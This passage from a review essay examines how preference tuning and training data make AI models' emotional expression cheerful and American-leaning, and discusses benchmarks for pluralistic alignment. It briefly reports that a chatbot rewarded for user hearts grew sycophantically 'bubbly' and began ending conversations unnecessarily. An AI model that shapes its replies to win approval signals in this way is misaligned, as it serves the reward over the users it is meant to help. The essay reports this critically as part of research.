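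Users of Meta's chatbot then received replies from one of the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Most visibly, the replies became more "positive and bubbly". A program that measures sentiment also scored their tone as more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks, even though the average length of replies barely changed.

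When one user expressed gratitude, the original version wished the user a wonderful day, while a tuned version hoped for a day full of joy, love and positivity and ended with "Keep smiling!" Users often give hearts to friendly goodbyes, so the version with the highest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

Only the weight on hearts differed between the versions, so this is direct evidence that rewarding people's reactions can make a model more cheerful. The experiment is similar to the controlled comparison that Hu and colleagues lacked, but even the version that ignored hearts had already gone through preference tuning, so it measured the effect of adding one more reward. Hearts from users also differ from the judgments of paid raters, who follow instructions.

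Users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a small number of reactions changed the tone for everyone. Han and colleagues did not report results by country. Nobody has shown that Americans give hearts more freely than Germans, but if they do, the tuning would follow American taste more closely.

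Reward models, which are trained on raters' choices to score responses, are a less clear case. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten of them. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's top answers included "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy".

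A question about the greatest thing invites pleasant answers, but the reward models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. This bias reversed when the question was negative, so the models don't always prefer positive words. The ten models also differed considerably, even when their training was similar. Christian and colleagues focused on English because developers train reward models mainly on English data. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the models would misjudge a suitably reserved reply in Korean.

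For pictures, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that reward models encourage "toxic positivity" by scoring strong positive emotions higher and negative ones lower. They also found that these models penalize unconventional pictures even when the user asked for them. In one example, Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on the reward model HPSv3, while typical polished AI pictures score around 10 to 15. The painting is also distorted and has harsh colors, so its score doesn't show the effect of fear alone.

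Guo and colleagues also describe how HPSv3 came to reflect a narrow range of tastes. Almost 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40, and each had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time to qualify. The developers kept only pairs of pictures for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. If some annotators preferred a restrained face and others a beaming one, the developers would probably have dropped the pair, and the model would have learned nothing from the disagreement.

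The face-editing experiment by Mannering and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that reward models give smiling faces higher scores. Attractiveness was the most influential feature for four of the five models tested, all of which were trained on human preferences. Smiling was not in the top five for any of them. As with the LAION predictor, smiling's absence from the top five only limits how large its effect could be. For PickScore, the fifth feature had a correlation of 0.51, so smiling could have a fairly high correlation and still rank lower.

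Smiles may instead be a side effect of tuning models to produce attractive faces. In a survey by Mannering and colleagues, 47 people ranked faces they found attractive as better pictures, even when told to judge only image quality. Tuning on such preferences made generated faces younger and more feminine. Doh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's happy faces resembled its attractive ones. Many image models also show women smiling more than men. Tuning a model to produce attractive young women could therefore produce more smiles without rewarding smiling itself. Nobody appears to have tested this by counting smiles before and after tuning.

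Some users have noticed both kinds of positivity. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, one participant found that GPT-4 made her deliberately cool letter much warmer. Another recalled DALL·E 3 adding butterflies to a picture of a tornado. These anecdotes can't show whether the training data, the rewriting step or the tuning was responsible.

### Emotion as paid work

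The idea that an employer can prescribe a worker's feelings long predates chatbots. In 1979, the American sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild introduced the term "feeling rules" for shared norms about what people should try to feel. A display rule may require a wedding guest to smile, whereas a feeling rule requires the guest to try to be happy. Her 1983 book *The Managed Heart* described how companies make such rules a condition of employment, and called the work of following them emotional labor. Flight attendants, for example, had to seem friendly to rude passengers, and many tried to feel friendly so that their smiles would look sincere.

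Preference tuning resembles this training. A company decides what manner it wants, rewards behavior that fits, and applies the result to customers it has never met. It also has a commercial reason to do so, much like an airline that trains its staff to smile because it wants passengers to come back. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

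Hochschild worried about workers who lost touch with their own feelings after managing them all day for pay. The comparison with models fails here because none of the studies found a private feeling that the cheerful tone conceals. The hidden layer that Hu and colleagues propose consists of cultural patterns learned from text, not suppressed irritation.

Hochschild's other main example was bill collectors, whose job could require them to be stern and suspicious so that debtors would pay. Service jobs therefore don't always require cheerfulness. A chatbot that uses the same upbeat tone for a complaint, a condolence letter and a tax question resembles one kind of service worker, whose job is to keep customers happy.

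Pleasantness alone is poor evidence that this manner is American, since "service with a smile" is a common rule worldwide. But politeness to customers takes different forms. An Iranian taxi driver may show it by telling a passenger that the ride is free, while a Korean announcement uses formal verb endings that create distance. Personal enthusiasm, compliments and exclamation marks are a more specific style, which many people associate with American shops and restaurants.

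The default could therefore be both a service persona and American. It might be more cheerful than ordinary Americans but about as cheerful as an American waiter. Most studies compare models only with the general population, so they would miss this. The results from Hu and colleagues are ambiguous about whether the default is American. ERNIE rated pleasant states higher than GPT-4o did, so if these ratings measure the cheerful manner, it isn't confined to American companies' models. But English prompts raised the ratings in both models, as one might expect if they had learned the manner mainly from English text.

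Researchers could settle the question by collecting real customer-service chats from the United States, Japan, Iran and Germany, and giving models the same customers' messages in the original languages. If the models' Japanese replies resembled translated American service more than Japanese service, the persona would be American even though it didn't match Americans at home. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

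## What users want and how they are affected

A model can violate a country's norms for expressing emotion without bothering its users there. Surveys can show what people want from AI, and experiments can show whether people feel or write differently when a model's output doesn't fit their culture.

### What people say they want

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about an imagined future AI with one of six uses, such as running a home, coaching students or protecting wildlife. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control the AI and to feel a connection with it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with feelings and emotions or one without.

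| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Wanted an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Wanted an AI with a personal connection to people | 21% | 36% | 66% |

The percentages are calculated from the published averages, in which each answer counted as 1 or 2.

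Most of the Chinese respondents wanted an AI that has emotions, while most European Americans did not. This complicates the idea that a model should be cooler toward Chinese users because Chinese people show less emotion. But the survey didn't cover which emotions the AI should have or how openly it should show them, so someone who wants a connection with an AI might still dislike exclamation marks. The two American groups also differed, so developers have no single American preference to match.

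This is an early finding about what people say they want. Nobody in the survey used a chatbot, and an AI that monitors wildlife has hardly any manner of expression. The Chinese respondents were 70% men and on average about nine years younger than the European Americans, but the differences between groups held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. *AI and Culture*, a later review by Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela (2024), is consistent with the finding. It suggests that people from individualist cultures more often see AI as separate from themselves and as a threat to their autonomy, but it summarizes other research and doesn't repeat the survey.

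### Pictures adapted to the viewer's region

Psychologists often use pictures to make participants feel a particular emotion, and most of the available pictures show Western settings. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) built a library of 847 generated pictures for 12 states, including joy, fear, disgust and a neutral state. They used language models to write the prompts and image models, including Midjourney, to make the pictures. They then adapted some pictures to six broad regions or cultures, such as African, Indian and Latin American. Researchers from those cultures checked the adapted pictures, and the team corrected about a third of them.

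About 1,000 people rated pictures adapted to their own region and pictures adapted to other regions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the intended emotion 4.70 on average for the matching pictures and 4.61 for the others, a Cohen's d of only 0.05. The gain was 0.20 points for amusement, with none for joy. Behnke and colleagues estimated from viewers' comparisons of pairs of pictures that the smallest difference people notice is about 0.32 points. Most viewers would therefore not notice the average benefit of a cultural match.

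The library shows that people can steer image models toward different cultural settings, at least when local experts correct the mistakes. It doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because the participants didn't compare the corrected pictures with the uncorrected ones. Behnke and colleagues suggest that the gain was small either because globalization has exposed people everywhere to similar pictures or because emotional reactions are more universal than they expected. The sample may also have contributed, since all the participants took the study in English through an online research platform and were probably more used to foreign pictures than most people in their countries.

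The ratings measured what viewers felt, not whether an expression looked right to them. A Korean viewer might feel happy when looking at a beaming family and still think that the grandmother would never smile like that. The East Asian users who complained about big smiles in generated portraits were judging whether the expressions looked right. The team also found it hard to generate faces that were not attractive, so the regional versions may have shared a polished look that made them more alike.

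### Writing with a model's suggestions

Writing assistants affect what people write as well as what they read. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore.

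The researchers converted each text into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between every Indian text and every American text on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everyone did. To find out whose writing had become more like the other's, they also compared texts that one group wrote with suggestions to texts that the other wrote without them. Suggestions made Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations more similar to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations more similar to unaided Indian writing.

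Indian writing therefore moved further, but both shifts were small, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Indians also took more of their text from the model (53% against 42%), which may explain part of the difference. The reported statistical significance is also overstated, because the researchers treated 2,784 pairs of unaided texts as separate observations although only 53 people wrote them.

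Much of the change may be in content. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three Indians who had suggestions wrote about sushi, while none without them did. Only the leave request email called for politeness toward a superior. A program trained to tell Indian from American versions of this email was right 82.9% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time for the emails written with suggestions, so the difference had almost disappeared. But the program could have used people's reasons for taking leave as well as their politeness.

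The study didn't measure emotional expression in any of its four tasks. The closest evidence is a published pair of essays about Diwali. The essay written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while the one written with suggestions ended with "happiness and warmth". That ending resembles the generic cheerfulness of a service persona, but one pair of essays can't show a trend.

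Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Americans benefited more from the tool, but this is true only of the speed gained per accepted suggestion. Suggestions saved Indians about 99 seconds per task and Americans about 71, which was not a significant difference. Even if the tool kept suggesting Christmas, an Indian user could reasonably find it worth using for the time saved.

### Apologies to the boss

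Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, measured politeness more directly. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a boss in their own language. The emails asked for a favor, refused a task or disagreed with a decision. Everyone wrote the first email alone. For each of the other two, they could start from a draft and edit it freely. One draft was direct and the other was deferential.

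The researchers counted apologies, indirect requests and similar markers of deference. When writing alone, Japanese workers used more of them than Americans did. The table shows how the number of markers per 100 words changed when the same people used a draft.

| Writers | With a direct draft | With a deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Drafts changed the writer's style a lot when they didn't fit the writer's culture, and hardly at all when they did. This happened in both directions, so it isn't specific to American models or non-Western users. The style changed because people kept most of the draft's wording. On average, 87% of the words in the Japanese workers' final emails came from the draft when it was direct, and 90% when it was deferential. They edited the direct drafts slightly more, but far too little to restore their usual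 style.

These shifts are probably larger than those in ordinary use. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts with the greatest contrast in style and analyzed only people who had requested a draft both times (97% of the Japanese but only 64% of the Americans). They found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more deferential drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. A Japanese worker who uses these models in Japanese may therefore get a draft closer to local norms than the direct one in the experiment.

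### Why the mismatch might not matter

There is a good case that a foreign manner does users little harm. People often like warmth, even when they would show less of it themselves. In Meta's experiment, the bubbliest chatbot version earned the most hearts. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), a study of how people in China interact with a chatbot, cites earlier research in which users clearly preferred robots that seemed warm. Most Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' survey wanted an AI with emotions.

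People also make allowances for outsiders. An Iranian host is unlikely to be offended when a tourist accepts the first offer of tea, because the tourist isn't expected to know taarof. A chatbot may get the same allowance or more, since it has no rank and no intention of insulting anyone. Someone who would distrust a grinning salesperson may regard a chatbot's enthusiasm as a harmless quirk.

The picture study adds some support, because a cultural match made little difference to what viewers felt. A single friendly manner might be better if few people notice the benefits of adapting a model and adapting it risks stereotyping users by nationality.

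However, users don't always excuse a machine. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) asked 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua to discuss issues such as abortion or genetically modified food with a Llama chatbot in their native language. One version of the chatbot presented several sides of the issue, while another stubbornly defended one side. Latin Americans labeled replies "disrespectful" more often than Americans did, whichever version they talked to.

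This suggests that people apply social rules to chatbots, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and Latin Americans may have used the label more readily. The comments quoted in the paper also criticize the content. A Brazilian participant, for example, said that a reply lacked knowledge and read like an essay for a school exam.

The experiment also somewhat supports the view that a cultural mismatch does little harm. Only Americans became more empathetic toward other cultures, and they did so because they enjoyed the conversation. Part of this gain appeared when the chatbot presented views from another country, so they didn't need a cultural match to benefit.

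### Whose manners the reader sees

The comparison with a foreigner works best when the model speaks as itself, but fails when a user sends the model's writing to someone else. A boss in Osaka who receives an unusually blunt refusal from an employee may not know that a model drafted it. The boss will probably blame the employee, having no reason to make the allowance a foreigner would get.

The results of Sakai and colleagues matter most here because their participants kept nearly all of the drafts' wording. The researchers suggest that too little deference harms a Japanese employee more than too much harms an American one. That is plausible, but no bosses read the emails, so the experiment can't show whether the writers would have lost any goodwill.

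Pictures can cause the same problem. Students in Russia and South Korea rated smiling strangers as less intelligent, so a job applicant in either country who uses a generated portrait with a broad smile might make a poor impression. The applicant might like the picture and never learn of its effect, so asking users whether they are satisfied would miss this harm.

### Advice and emotional support

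Advice can also affect people who never see the model's reply. Won and Hu found that models recommend confrontation more often in English than in East Asian languages. A Korean employee who asks for advice in English may therefore be more likely to be told to confront her manager. If confrontation is unwise in her office, she bears the consequences. But Won and Hu didn't follow anyone who acted on the advice, so this harm is plausible but hasn't been measured.

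In emotional support, how a reply is worded is a large part of the help. Someone who has just lost a parent may want a quiet sentence or two and find a warm paragraph about their feelings intrusive. *Feeling Machines* (2025) points out that people in some cultures don't necessarily take emotional restraint for a lack of empathy. Ratings of how empathetic a reply sounds, like those in *I Understand How You Feel*, therefore can't show whether the reply helped. Researchers would have to ask people in several countries, after a real conversation, whether they felt better and would confide in the model again.

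### Changes that outlast the conversation

Small shifts in style could add up. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people accept Western-style suggestions and publish the results, which then become training data for the next models. Sakai and colleagues describe a social version, in which people who receive more direct emails come to expect directness and write that way themselves. Norms for expression can change greatly within 50 years, as the smiles in American yearbooks show.

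None of these experiments with AI lasted longer than one session, so they provide no evidence that such a long-term shift is happening. Japanese and American workers still wrote very different emails without AI in 2026, which is mild evidence against a large shift so far. Sakai and colleagues also asked how often each person used AI for work email. The team could use the answers to check whether frequent users write less distinctively without AI, though people who already write directly might be keener on using it. A stronger test would be to randomly assign workers to receive direct or deferential AI drafts for several months, then see how they write without AI.

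Even a lasting change would not harm everyone. A young Japanese employee who is tired of apologizing to her boss might be glad if AI drafts made directness normal. An older colleague who has never used the software might find the more direct emails rude.

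## What the evidence means for claims of pluralistic alignment

Whether a model with a cheerful default can be called pluralistic depends on the definition of pluralism. In a 2024 paper that introduced the terms later studies use, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

### Three ways to be pluralistic

An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer to a question in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked whether a city should close its center to cars, such a model would lay out the main positions instead of picking one.

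A steerable model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a school of philosophy or a cultural group. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of Italians support a policy, a model that represents Italians should support it in about 30 of 100 separate runs.

A model that lists every view can make weak positions look as good as strong ones, and one that matches a population's views will repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them. The second approach, distributional pluralism, also requires a target population, and it is unclear who that should be for a general product like ChatGPT. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, argues that any claim of pluralism should name the people whose judgments define success.

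Sorensen and colleagues had opinions and values in mind, but their definitions can also apply to expression. Overton pluralism needs the most changes, because a written answer can contain several opinions, but a face has one expression at a time and a condolence letter can't be both effusive and restrained. Researchers would therefore have to examine several outputs together, such as four pictures generated from one prompt. Judges from the country in question would first decide which expressions suit the occasion. The researchers would then calculate coverage, the share of those expressions that appears in the set, and validity, the share of the set that the judges accept. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both for opinions, because a model can raise its coverage by producing more of everything, including views that nobody holds. An image model could similarly raise its coverage by producing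 more kinds of expression, including unsuitable ones such as grimaces.

This difference between opinions and expressions weakens one defense of preference tuning. Tuned models give less varied answers than untuned ones, but *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the apparent loss of variety to better quality control and to longer answers, which combine what an untuned model would have said across several answers. One long answer that covers several opinions may be a good substitute for several shorter ones, but it can't be both warm and reserved in tone.

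An easy test of steerability is to prompt a model for an expression, such as "a reserved face", and check whether it draws it. A harder test is to prompt for a group, such as "a Polish man", and compare the results with data from Poles. A distributional test compares how often each expression appears in the model's pictures and in real ones.

### How one model can pass and fail

Suppose that 50% of the people in a country's ordinary portraits look reserved, 35% smile mildly and 15% smile broadly. An image model that gets no instruction about expression draws 5% reserved faces, 15% mild smiles and 80% broad smiles. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the differences:

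TV = ½ × (|0.05 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.35| + |0.80 − 0.15|) = ½ × (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.65) = 0.65

The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A distance of 0.65 means that 65% of the model's faces would need a different expression to match the population, so the model fails the distributional test.

Suppose someone requests 100 portraits of each expression by name, and the model gets 97 of the reserved faces, 94 of the mild smiles and all 100 broad smiles right. It passes the easy steerability test almost perfectly, but it still rarely draws reserved faces unless asked. Its developer could truthfully call it steerable, while users who don't think to mention expression would still get mostly broad smiles.

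The hard test, naming the country, is more informative but can also mislead. The table shows two ways the model might respond. The last column gives the model's average score minus the population's, counting a reserved face as 0, a mild smile as 1 and a broad smile as 2.

| Invented portraits | Reserved | Mild smile | Broad smile | Distance from population | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
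| Real population | 50% | 35% | 15% | – | – |
| Model, no country named | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.65 | +1.10 |
| Country named, weak response | 15% | 25% | 60% | 0.45 | +0.80 |
| Country named, caricature | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.45 | −0.59 |

Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring faithful steering by how much closer the prompt brings the model to the real population. Two responses that each reduce the distance by 0.20 get the same score, even if most people still smile broadly in one and almost everyone has become solemn in the other. Reporting only the improvement would therefore score a stereotype the same as a partial correction. The average error distinguishes them because its sign shows whether people smile too much or too little compared with the real population.

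Small distances mean little when the samples are small. Two random samples of 100 real portraits from this population would differ by about 0.08 on average by chance.

A model can also match a country as a whole while misrepresenting groups within it. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two rates. Both the people and the model choose the option 50% of the time overall, so the overall distance between them is zero, but the distance within each group is 0.6. Similarly, an image model could match a country's overall smile rate by making women smile too much and men too little. This is a realistic worry because many image models draw smiling women more often than smiling men.

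### What existing benchmarks measure

Most tests of pluralism since 2025 measure opinions or values. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 60 questions about politics and values, such as gun control. The 1,208 participants were representative of the United States population. Each wrote a view on three of the questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented their perspective. The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and counted a model's answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

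The models each covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average, and all eight together covered only 69%. Participants judged whether an answer included their perspective, so a model could score well even if they disliked its tone. Tone may also have influenced the ratings, but nobody measured it.

Automated tests are probably even less sensitive to how a model expresses itself. Mundada and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split people's comments into separate claims and check how many of them a model's answer covers. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a model to include several viewpoints in one answer and scored it partly with software that judges whether one text implies another. Such software would probably treat "No, I can't" and "I'm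 very sorry, but I'm afraid I can't" as nearly equivalent. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measures how prominent different topics are in models' answers, but not how the models talk about them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies to everyday requests. The replies differed in their values, such as whether they were traditional or secular, and whether they put economic and physical security ("survival") or personal autonomy ("self-expression") first. "Self-expression" here does not mean showing one's feelings. The English replies of 21 models were so similar that they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

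The team then created Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between replies, made by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset may contain evidence about emotional expression, although it was not designed to measure it. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and one liked a reply for "its measured advice". Researchers could search these explanations for remarks about warmth, politeness and enthusiasm, and check whether the remarks differ by country.

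*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that teaches models to reproduce a range of answers. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, film ratings and random numbers. They compared models' answers with the spread of human answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On survey questions from many countries, an untuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 0.094, the ordinary tuned version 0.270 and the spectrum-tuned version 0.077. Across 21 comparisons with untuned models, spectrum tuning improved the match in 10, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in one.

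This is good evidence that ordinary tuning narrows the range of answers and that a different kind of training can restore it. But the data closest to emotional expression are people's judgments of sarcasm, irony and politeness. For the politeness ratings, Pei and Jurgens (2023, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*) asked people to imagine that an email came from a colleague and rate how polite it was. The 506 raters were recruited to be roughly representative of the United States, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). A model trained on their ratings would learn how Americans judge an email's politeness but not how a Korean would react to it.

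*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) comes closest to testing manner. It measures how much of the range of human writing a model can reach. The researchers had five open models write Harry Potter fan fiction, converted each passage into a vector, and counted a human passage as reached if at least one model passage was close to it. The models reached 47% of them on average, while an equally large sample of other people's writing reached 89%. The fan fiction passages that the models missed were more likely to have fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. On two creativity tasks, the models reached 35% and 39%, and people again about 89%.

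The same method could be applied to thank-you notes or condolences from several countries. All the writers would need to respond to the same event. Otherwise, a model might miss a note because of its subject rather than its tone.

None of these benchmarks compares how much emotion a model shows with how much people in a given country show. Research on opinions also has a gap. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the 29 works that met their criteria by kind of pluralism and by whose preferences they measured, listing some works more than once for a total of 38 entries. Only four entries concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those compared countries or social groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, for example, measured which views Americans hold, so their results can't show whether a model covers the range of views in Japan.

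### Developers' claims and the evidence they need

According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Meta said it wanted its Llama 4 models to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not to favor some views over others. The first part is a claim of Overton pluralism, and the people who hold the views should judge whether it is true. Llama 4 Maverick was among the eight models in the benchmark, and none covered much more than 40% of the viewpoints. Presenting "both sides" may not be enough, since participants held six distinct views on gun control.

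The second part of Meta's claim, about not favoring some views, needs separate evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this result is weak, but it suggests that success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the other. Neither part of the claim concerns tone.

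Meta's Community Alignment aims to make language models work better for a diverse global population. In its experiments, training on more varied sets of replies made models much easier to steer toward any of four kinds of values. Fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, but an AI judge chose the winners. Evidence that the method serves people in India better would require new Indian participants to prefer the fine-tuned models' replies. To support a claim about manner, they would also have to rate tone separately from content.

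OpenAI's settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji imply a claim of steerability. Counting exclamation marks at each setting can easily show that the settings change the tone of replies. Showing that they suit users around the world would require people in several countries to try them and say whether any setting produces a fitting reply. If the least warm setting is still too familiar for a formal letter in Japanese, the control works but its range is too small.

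Claims that a model is "culturally aligned" usually concern steering too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes better alignment with particular cultures as a popular use of steerable pluralism. Such claims need independent human data from the culture, because a prompt can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, models answered differently as Americans and as Latin Americans, but the American persona was still too friendly and its answers varied too little.

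Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the prompt to see whether the result holds, and including questions on which the groups hardly differ. Matsumoto's survey has a suitable question about emotional expression, because American and Japanese students considered it almost equally appropriate to show happiness with family. If a model draws Japanese families as more solemn than American ones at a happy reunion, it may be showing a difference that doesn't exist.

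Wu and Bodhwani want researchers who report a pluralism result to state what kind of pluralism they claim, which people they used as a reference, how they collected the human and model answers, and which measure tests the claim. A study of emotional expression should also specify the setting and the audience, because the same smile rate could be right for wedding photographs and wrong for passport photographs.

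### Does manner belong to alignment?

On one view, a model's manner is a matter of product design rather than alignment. Alignment normally means making a system act according to human intentions and values, and someone who asks for tax advice and gets accurate advice with too many exclamation marks has received what they wanted. If every mismatch of taste counted as misalignment, the word would become less useful for serious problems such as deception. A company could also advertise progress on alignment after only adding a tone setting.

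The way a feeling is expressed is sometimes central to what a person asks for. Someone who wants help with an apology needs one that the recipient will accept as an apology. A model that takes an Iranian host's first offer at face value has done the wrong thing by local standards, however pleasant its wording. People also disagree about which feelings are worth having, and these disagreements are as much about values as disagreements over religion or family are. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. It would be odd to treat that preference as a matter of values but not a preference for a quiet reply over an effusive one.

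Training doesn't separate manner from behavior either. When Meta rewarded its chatbot for earning hearts, the replies became bubblier, but the chatbot also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

The objection is convincing for the tax advice but not for apologies, refusals and condolences. Manner can reasonably count as part of alignment when the people affected would find a mistake disrespectful or hurtful, or when a developer claims that its model fits their culture. Counting it doesn't require treating too many smiles as seriously as deception.

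### Does adapting to nationality respect people or stereotype them?

If a model doesn't adapt, the people whose norms are furthest from its default have to notice the problem, explain their customs and correct its drafts themselves. Models can often do better when they have a cue, as two did when the taarof scenarios were in Persian. A person who writes in Persian about declining a host's offer probably wants the model to account for the ritual.

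Ideal affect varies widely within each national group, so nationality is a weak guide to what an individual wants. A chatbot that became reserved whenever a user had a Japanese name would misjudge many of those users, and some would find this more insulting than generic friendliness. Adapting to nationality may also have only a small benefit, as it did when researchers adapted emotional pictures to viewers' regions.

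Much of this dispute comes from treating two tasks as one. One task is describing a population, as when an image model is asked for 100 portraits of Japanese people. The model should show the range of expressions found in comparable photographs, including broad smiles. That isn't stereotyping, because no single expression stands for everyone. The caricature in the invented example fails by this standard, even though reserved faces are the most common in that country.

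A chatbot talking to one person is not describing a population, so it should rely mainly on what it knows about the situation, such as the language, the relationship between the writer and the recipient, and how formally the user writes. If it knows only the user's nationality, it should treat this as weak evidence and set it aside as soon as the user shows a different preference.

It also matters who judges whether a depiction is accurate. Participants in the workshops for *Back to the Communities* concluded that members of a culture should evaluate how models depict it. They are more likely to notice stereotypes, but a few evaluators can't speak for a whole country, since even a young Korean and her grandfather might disagree about the same smile.

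### Is some default unavoidable?

A portrait has to have some expression, and even a blank face can look cold or sad. A Korean sentence needs an ending that marks a level of formality. When a user doesn't specify the expression or formality, the model has to choose, and no choice is obviously neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) observes that researchers haven't argued that the midpoint of a political test or the distribution of public opinion is neutral. Likewise, a mild smile isn't neutral just because it falls halfway between a frown and a grin, or because it matches the world's average smile.

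The same paper points out that adding one group's perspective to an answer can reduce another group's approval of it. A similar conflict is likely with tone, since an apology that one reader finds polite may be tiresome to another. If every default favors somebody, the honest course may be for developers to disclose theirs and let users change it. A specific disclosure, such as "In our tests, 80% of portraits showed a broad smile when the prompt did not mention expression," would be much more useful to users than a warning that the model may have cultural biases.

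Still, needing some default doesn't justify any particular one. A default that suits most of a product's users is better than one that suits few, and a developer can choose different defaults for different languages. An image model doesn't need a single default, because it can vary the expression from one picture to the next. A chatbot has less freedom, because switching between effusive and curt replies would be unsettling.

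Disclosure also reaches only the user, not the people who receive the user's emails and portraits. Choice leaves the work of changing the default to the people it serves worst. Disclosure and choice are therefore a sensible minimum, but the developer is still responsible for picking a good default.

### Comparing the remedies

When one missing fact would change the reply, the most direct remedy is to ask the user for it, as the reply assistant in *PragAlign* does. Asking avoids guessing from nationality and suits messages to other people, where mistakes can do harm, but it would be tiresome before every casual answer.

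Models have difficulty knowing when to ask users what they prefer. *Spectrum Tuning* argues that a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, could act when it was confident about a user's preference and ask when it was not. But ordinary tuning made the calibration of the Gemma and Qwen models worse in all 10 comparisons with the untuned versions. A tuned model may therefore be confident that a user wants a cheerful reply when it should ask.

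Questions can also narrow a model's answers, since Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer viewpoints once they were given a user's beliefs. A model told that its user is a traditional Korean manager should adjust its verb endings, but it shouldn't leave out arguments the manager might dislike.

Local preference data could improve a model's default replies, so that users wouldn't have to ask for a different tone. But Zhang and colleagues show that recruiting raters in many countries isn't enough, because raters can choose only among the replies they see. When the researchers sampled four replies in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When they told the model to write four replies representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Similarly, if all four replies to a bereaved user are gushing, a Korean rater who would prefer a quiet one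 can't express that preference. A dataset on emotional expression would need replies that deliberately vary in tone but have the same content.

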